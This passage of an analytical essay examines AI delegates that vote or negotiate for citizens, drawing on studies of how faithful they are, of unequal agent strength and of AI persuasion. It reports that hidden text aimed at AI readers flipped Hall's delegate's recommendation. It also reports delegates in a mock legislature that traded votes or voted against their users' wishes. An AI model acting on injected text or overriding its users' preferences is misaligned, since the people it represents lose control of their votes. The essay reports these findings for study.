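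Evidence about political choices is a little more encouraging. Gudiño-Rosero used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models trained on some of these choices tended to predict the rest better than a rule that assigned each person the policies of the candidate on their side of politics, so the models had learned something about people's views beyond their party.

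In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash received the policy preferences of 6,022 German voters and recommended a party to each. Its recommendation matched an expert model's for just under 70% of them. The study classed about 10% of the recommendations as risking a poor match between voter and party. This level of agreement is useful for advice, but a delegate that voted without asking the person would act on the bad recommendations too.

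Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, tried the whole process with a class of thirty students, as he, Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew describe in Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing why. They later spent a class teaching their views to delegates that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On average, the delegates matched 62% of their students' votes, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

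Two delegates matched all ten votes. One student noticed that her delegate kept asking about subjects she had already covered, so she told it to ask the questions it expected her to find hardest. The other student told his delegate to argue with him. Hall's team put the odds of two perfect scores at about 1 in 4,600 if the delegates had tossed coins, but that comparison understates how easily luck could produce this result. If all thirty delegates had a 62% chance of getting each vote right, about one class in 40 would produce at least two perfect scores. The students' methods are worth testing again, though luck remains a plausible explanation.

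The class then put the delegates in a mock legislature, where the delegates could trade votes for tokens without the students intervening. One delegate sold its vote on an issue its student cared little about and spent the tokens on issues that mattered more to him. Another voted against all of its student's preferences without giving a clear reason. A third switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most, and many paid for votes they already had. The students had taught their delegates how they would vote, but rarely how much they cared about each issue or what they would refuse to trade away.

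Debating other delegates may introduce new errors. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites research in which AI agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings during a debate. A delegate could therefore represent the nurse's view accurately at the start and still drift away from it.

Hall also built a delegate for himself on the larger Claude Opus 4.5, as he describes in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. He gave it a divisive proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting against it, for the reasons Hall would have given. He then added misleading text to the proposal, aimed at AI readers and invisible to people, and the delegate changed its recommendation. It had learned Hall's values correctly but relied on false claims about the proposal. Hall now advises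 people to treat such systems as one adviser among several and not to let them vote unsupervised.

### Stated wishes or long-term interests

Matching a person's votes is the right standard only if an AI delegate should do what its user would have done. Political theorists have long disputed whether human representatives should act this way. They use "delegate" more narrowly, for a representative who votes as constituents would, while a "trustee" uses independent judgement about what is good for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role to the voters of Bristol in 1774. An AI system could take either role.

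Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two using 100 fictional American voters that GPT-4o had invented. In one condition, language models predicted how each voter would vote. In the other, they acted as trustees and estimated how well a yes or no vote would serve the voter. One version of the trustee rated each option from 0 to 100 for six successive five-year periods and combined the ratings:

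U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the rating for the first five years, u₅ is the rating for the last five, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee votes yes if yes has the higher total.

Suppose the nurse's neighbour wants cash payments. A model might rate a yes vote at 80, 60, 50, 40, 40 and 40, and a no vote at 40, 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70. Yes wins by 131 to 95 if α is 0.5, but no wins by 360 to 310 if α is 1. The neighbour's vote depends on a number a designer chose and on a model's guesses about the next 30 years.

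In the experiment, trustees that gave weight to the long term moved towards expert opinion where experts largely agreed. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% of the fictional voters to nearly all of them. On contested questions, votes moved towards the model's default answer, the one it gave when it had no voter to represent. With GPT-4o, the share of votes matching that answer rose from 63% to 83%.

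The change was very uneven, and the people whose votes changed most were those who had initially disagreed with the models. On contested questions, Republican voters' agreement with the models' positions rose from 19% to about 62%, while Democrats' fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% among voters earning less than $50,000, and from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000.

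Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed decisions and respect for users' views. The evidence that trustees make better-informed decisions is weaker than it looks, because the models' own positions matched the expert consensus on every issue that had one. The trustees' votes may reflect those positions rather than good reasoning about voters' interests. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could say whether the trustees had served them well.

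Following stated wishes has a problem too, because people often have no settled view. Hall's students found this on many of the shareholder proposals. A delegate that must vote anyway has to guess, and it then acts as a trustee whether or not its designer intended it to. A sensible alternative, used in Habermolt's instructions, is to have the delegate admit that it has no clear position.

### Can deliberation be delegated?

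Some critics would object even to a delegate that never made a mistake. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI should help citizens deliberate without doing it for them. People who deliberate learn about an issue, come to understand their opponents and may change their minds. They also become more willing to accept decisions they dislike. The nurse gets none of these benefits if the delegate does the arguing.

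Enríquez and colleagues also worry that people who let AI form their opinions will become worse at forming them. They prefer tools that make users think, and point to an experiment by Enríquez in which a chatbot asked people to explain the arguments for their views and added no information. Participants' positions became less extreme. The researchers' argument is about how designers should build AI, and they accept that such tools have so far worked in carefully designed settings but not reliably everywhere.

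In the abstract of *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, a paper presented at Stanford University, the political theorist Lowry Pressly argues that researchers have paid relatively little attention to how AI affects civic education and the experience of citizenship. The paper considers what people may lose, as well as gain, when they deliberate with machines. Tests of fidelity don't measure these effects on citizens because they compare only votes and outcomes.

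Low and Duys concede that a good part of deliberation's value lies in the process, and that predicting what someone wants is very different from having a mandate to act for them. They reply that most people are absent from most decisions that affect them. A tenants' committee or an online community will not convene everyone, because that costs too much. They argue that a delegate is an improvement for someone who would otherwise have no say, but they do not want it to replace people who already take part.

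The reply is persuasive where people would otherwise go unheard. It is less persuasive where a government already consults its citizens, because delegates would give that government an easier way to claim that everyone had taken part. Busy people would probably rely on delegates most, while those with more time could still speak for themselves. On Habermolt, the delegates that worked without their users had the most similar opinions, so the busiest people might get the least distinctive representation.

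If the interview challenges the user, it might preserve some of the benefits of deliberation and produce a more faithful delegate, but it would also take up some of the time that delegates are supposed to save. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* notes that the same tool can strengthen a skill in one setting and replace it in another, and both happened in Hall's class. One student's delegate put into words a principle about transparency that he held but had never stated. At other times, students felt that they were letting Claude think for them.

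## Unequal agents, unresponsive institutions and shaped preferences

Even if better interviews and models eventually produce delegates that always vote as their users would, those users could still lose influence. The nurse's delegate might faithfully argue for hospitals in every consultation on the AI tax, but AI companies could send stronger agents to the same negotiations, the government might ignore the result, and other AI systems might already have changed what the nurse wants.

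### Stronger agents on the other side

Kulveit (2025) argues against relying on personal AI representatives, starting from the fact that companies and states pursue goals too. If every citizen gets an agent, these organisations presumably will as well, and whoever pays for more computing power will have a more capable agent.

Kulveit thinks AI will add to the advantage large companies already have from being able to afford better lawyers than their opponents. Companies now rely on human thinking, so a person who sues one can hope to outwit the people on the other side. The person has less hope of doing so with a cheap model if the company's model uses far more computation. Companies also lose time and information when they spread decisions across many employees, and AI would reduce those losses. Kulveit presents this as a bet, since nobody has a good theory of how gaps in ability affect what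 negotiators agree on.

Even if both sides had the same model, the company would still have an advantage in coordination. The company can run thousands of copies that share information and follow one plan, whereas citizens' delegates represent people who disagree, such as the nurse and the neighbour who wants cash payments. Kulveit concludes that delegates are worth having, but that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

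### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers some evidence on how a weaker agent disadvantages its user. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents trade their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then wrote listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

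Anthropic ran four parallel markets with the same employees. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller model that Hall's students used. The employees did not know about this difference. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and after its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

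For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so a user with the weaker agent lost 12 or 13% of the price of a typical deal. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

The employees barely noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, even though they had seen their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus. A split at least that favourable to Opus would occur about one time in six if the model did not affect people's preferences. Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help, once Anthropic accounted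 for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for.

The participants were volunteers at an AI company, trading cheap goods with colleagues and spending their employer's money. A company negotiating over its taxes would have far more reason to invest in a strong agent. The survey results are more worrying, because people who can't tell they got a poor bargain have no reason to demand a better agent.

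### Can rules protect the weaker side?

A more capable model does not always get the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between buyers and sellers in a supply chain, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When two models from the same company met, the division of the gains shifted by roughly 17 percentage points depending on whether the stronger or the weaker one was selling. Capability was a poor predictor of the split when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's flagship was highly capable but kept only 27% of the gains when selling to other companies' flagships, while Google's kept 48%.

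The patience setting in each agent's instructions mattered most, accounting for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. This suggests another advantage for large organisations, because a company that negotiates thousands of times can try many settings and keep the best, while the nurse will probably use the default.

Some safeguards would be easy to add. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the flagships. An automatic check on profits would block such contracts. A similar check could stop a citizen's delegate from accepting any deal that leaves its user worse off than no deal. That would prevent the worst outcomes, but it wouldn't settle who gets most of the gains. Restricting agents to numerical offers didn't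 equalise the shares either, since it helped buyers with some companies' models and sellers with others.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agentmandering*, tested rules that constrain both sides more tightly. Two language models, one acting for Republicans and one for Democrats, negotiated the boundaries of US electoral districts. A neutral program drew up 100 possible maps. One agent chose a map, and the other picked a single district from it to make permanent. They then swapped roles for the remaining territory and continued until they had divided the whole state, so neither could control the final map alone.

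The researchers then gave the parties models of different strength in seven swing states. They measured unfairness as the share of residents whose preferred party lost in their district. This share stayed lower than under the maps actually in use, and rose only slightly when one model was clearly more capable.

However, that measure can miss the advantage at issue. Suppose a state has three districts of 100 voters, which divide 55–45, 55–45 and 40–60 between two parties. The first party wins two seats, and 130 voters live in districts that their party lost. If the parties exchange all their votes, the second party wins two seats and the number is still 130. A stronger agent could therefore win seats for its side without worsening the map's score on this measure. Li and colleagues' results show that turn-taking keeps overall outcomes stable, but they are weaker evidence that it protects the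 side with the worse model.

### Coalitions and public delegates

People with weak agents might do better by combining them. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and the people it harms could settle privately if bargaining were easy. It is usually hard, because someone has to find everyone affected, learn what they want and get them to agree. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, thinks that AI agents could make these steps almost effortless. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price.

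This answers Kulveit's point about coordination well when the residents want much the same thing. Agreement on the AI tax would be harder, because delegates would have to trade one user's priorities against another's, and Free Systems found in Hall's class that current agents are not yet good at legislative dealmaking. A coalition also needs something to withhold, and the residents can charge the factory only if the law gives them a right to refuse the emissions. Krier accepts that assigning such rights is a political choice, and that a poor farmer in urgent need of cash might sell them cheaply.

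Krier also proposes that governments or charities provide basic delegates to people who can't afford them, much as courts provide public defenders. Vouchers for computing power could pay for better delegates, and the most generous support would go to democratic decisions and basic rights. Krier expects costs to fall enough to make the subsidy cheap, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's.

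The comparison with phones is doubtful if, as Kulveit expects, agents keep getting better as their owners spend more on computation. Public delegates would raise the minimum quality of agent available to people without limiting what a company could spend. Equality would be easier to enforce inside a formal assembly, whose rules could require every delegate to use the same model and have one vote. Companies could still use their stronger agents to lobby outside it.

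### Who controls the delegate?

A faithful delegate may not stay faithful, because its user doesn't own the model it runs on. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall points out that the company behind the model can change the delegate's behaviour at any time, and imagines a user who asks an agent to file a complaint against the company that built it. The nurse would be in a similar position if the delegate's model came from a company that pays the AI tax, and would have to trust that company not to soften the delegate's arguments.

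Hall wants companies to accept something close to a fiduciary duty, the obligation of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client, and wants technical means of detecting breaches. The constitutions that AI companies publish for their models fall short because each company writes, interprets and enforces its own and can rewrite it. Government-run delegates would avoid dependence on a company, but citizens would rely on the government for their representatives in disputes with it.

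Delegates also need access to the places where people make decisions. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how online platforms keep out users' agents with technical barriers, terms of service and lawsuits. A preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity points towards a standard under which an agent needs the platform's permission as well as its user's. Pattison and colleagues propose that people entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm. They have consumer services in mind, but the same dispute could arise over a consultation hosted on a privately owned platform.

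### A verdict that nobody has to obey

Even if the delegates are equally capable and free of outside control, and 80% of them vote to spend the AI tax on hospitals, a government that depends on that tax for its revenue can still spend the money on something else. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of neglect once a state no longer relies on people's cooperation.

In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Weinberg (2026) argues instead that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist but public institutions can't govern them. Governments lack technical staff, suitable purchasing rules and a legal framework. They write loose specifications, which vendors interpret to suit themselves, and they routinely waive their rights to audit the algorithms or use those rights poorly.

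Weinberg recommends hiring people who understand AI, certifying the tools and letting participants correct summaries before officials see them. Organisers could also work with independent auditors to compare what citizens recommended with what the government later did, and publish the results.

Weinberg's proposals would help a government that wants to listen to its citizens, but one that no longer needs them has little reason to fund such work. A public record of ignored recommendations would embarrass ministers only as long as voters could punish them. The proposals address a shortage of capacity, which is a real problem now, but not the loss of incentive that Kulveit and colleagues predict.

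### Would early legal powers help?

While governments still need their citizens, citizens could try to secure binding powers. For instance, a law might require a citizens' assembly to approve any change in how the government spends the AI tax. But the law would work only if the government kept obeying it after the balance of power had shifted.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, analyses this difficulty with a model of bargaining. The model pits humans against AI systems with goals of their own, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party is simply the people who control it. If that party does not care about everyone else, it will leave them better off than they were before AI only if:

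share of resources they need < (1 − θ) + γ

Here θ is the fraction of its productivity that the stronger party would keep without the weaker party, so 1 − θ measures how much the stronger party depends on the weaker one. The parameter γ is the damage the weaker party could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the stronger party's potential output.

Suppose people need 20% of all resources to live as well as before. If the stronger party would lose half its productivity without them, it would be better off giving them that much even if they posed no threat. If it would lose only 5%, they would also have to be able to destroy more than 15% of its output. Economic growth helps, because people need a smaller share when each unit of resources produces more. If they needed only 3%, the 5% loss could be enough. Mohseni assumes, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that the stronger party will depend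 less on people as AI improves. The model does not show this.

A party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. Mohseni concludes that people should negotiate lasting commitments while they still have leverage, since later terms would reflect the other side's greater power. But someone has to enforce those commitments, and if AI systems do it, people's safety depends on what those systems value and who controls them. Krier is more optimistic but runs into the same problem, since no outside authority can enforce a contract with a sovereign state and rulers can therefore break their word. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would at least give rulers more to lose by doing so.

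Early legal powers are still worth having. They would work best while human judges, officials and soldiers could refuse to take part in a breach, which is a good reason to keep people in those jobs. Oil wealth seems to do less to weaken established democracies than to stop autocracies from democratising, so rights already in place may be fairly durable. But a law cannot permanently replace the leverage that made the government accept it.

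Powers would last longest if they rested on something the government could not get elsewhere. In Mohseni's model, people gain nothing from being useful if the other side can play them off against one another. A coalition of delegates could prevent this, for example by coordinating a strike, but only while someone needed the strikers. Control over chips and data centres might provide leverage for longer, but only to whoever held it, and everyone else would depend on how the holders treated them.

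### Wishes that AI has shaped

Even a government that obeyed every vote might not protect people if AI had changed what they voted for. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would necessarily serve citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. Delegates that vote on everything would bring a country closer to direct democracy. If AI persuaded the nurse that hospitals needed no more money, a faithful delegate would argue against increasing their funding, and no test of fidelity would detect a problem.

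Culture has always shaped what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, so outside influence alone does not make a wish inauthentic. The new concern is that AI can be much more persuasive than people, which would favour whoever has the best systems. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows how much more each group of human persuaders moved opinion than a non-political chat did, and how much further AI moved it.

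| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour.

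Effects of this size could decide a close vote. Suppose 55 of 100 citizens oppose a tax cut for AI companies, and a company's chatbot talks to 15 of those opponents. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person. At those rates, the chatbot would persuade seven opponents and the tax cut would pass by 52 to 48. Human persuaders would win over four or five, leaving the tax cut just short of a majority. Every delegate would still report its user's new opinion correctly. In a real campaign, the other side would argue back, and few voters would volunteer for a 14-minute conversation, the median length in the experiment.

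AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Limiting chatbots' replies might therefore remove their advantage in a single conversation, though a company could still hold millions of conversations at once.

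Deliberation is also partly meant to let people change their minds when they learn new facts. The danger from AI persuasion is greatest when only one side can afford the most persuasive model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The choice of model could therefore matter in a campaign, as it does in a negotiation.

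Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinion straight after a conversation about one policy. The cultural change that worries Kulveit and colleagues would take years and involve most of what people read and watch, so the experiments are only weak evidence about it.

Delegates could make persuasion more effective by acting quickly on the views it changes. Krier imagines them voting continuously as their users' views develop, so a successful campaign could change policy before anyone had time to reconsider. Requiring a second vote some months later would give temporary effects time to fade and opponents time to reply. A second vote would not help against a slow change in values, because by then people would sincerely want the result.
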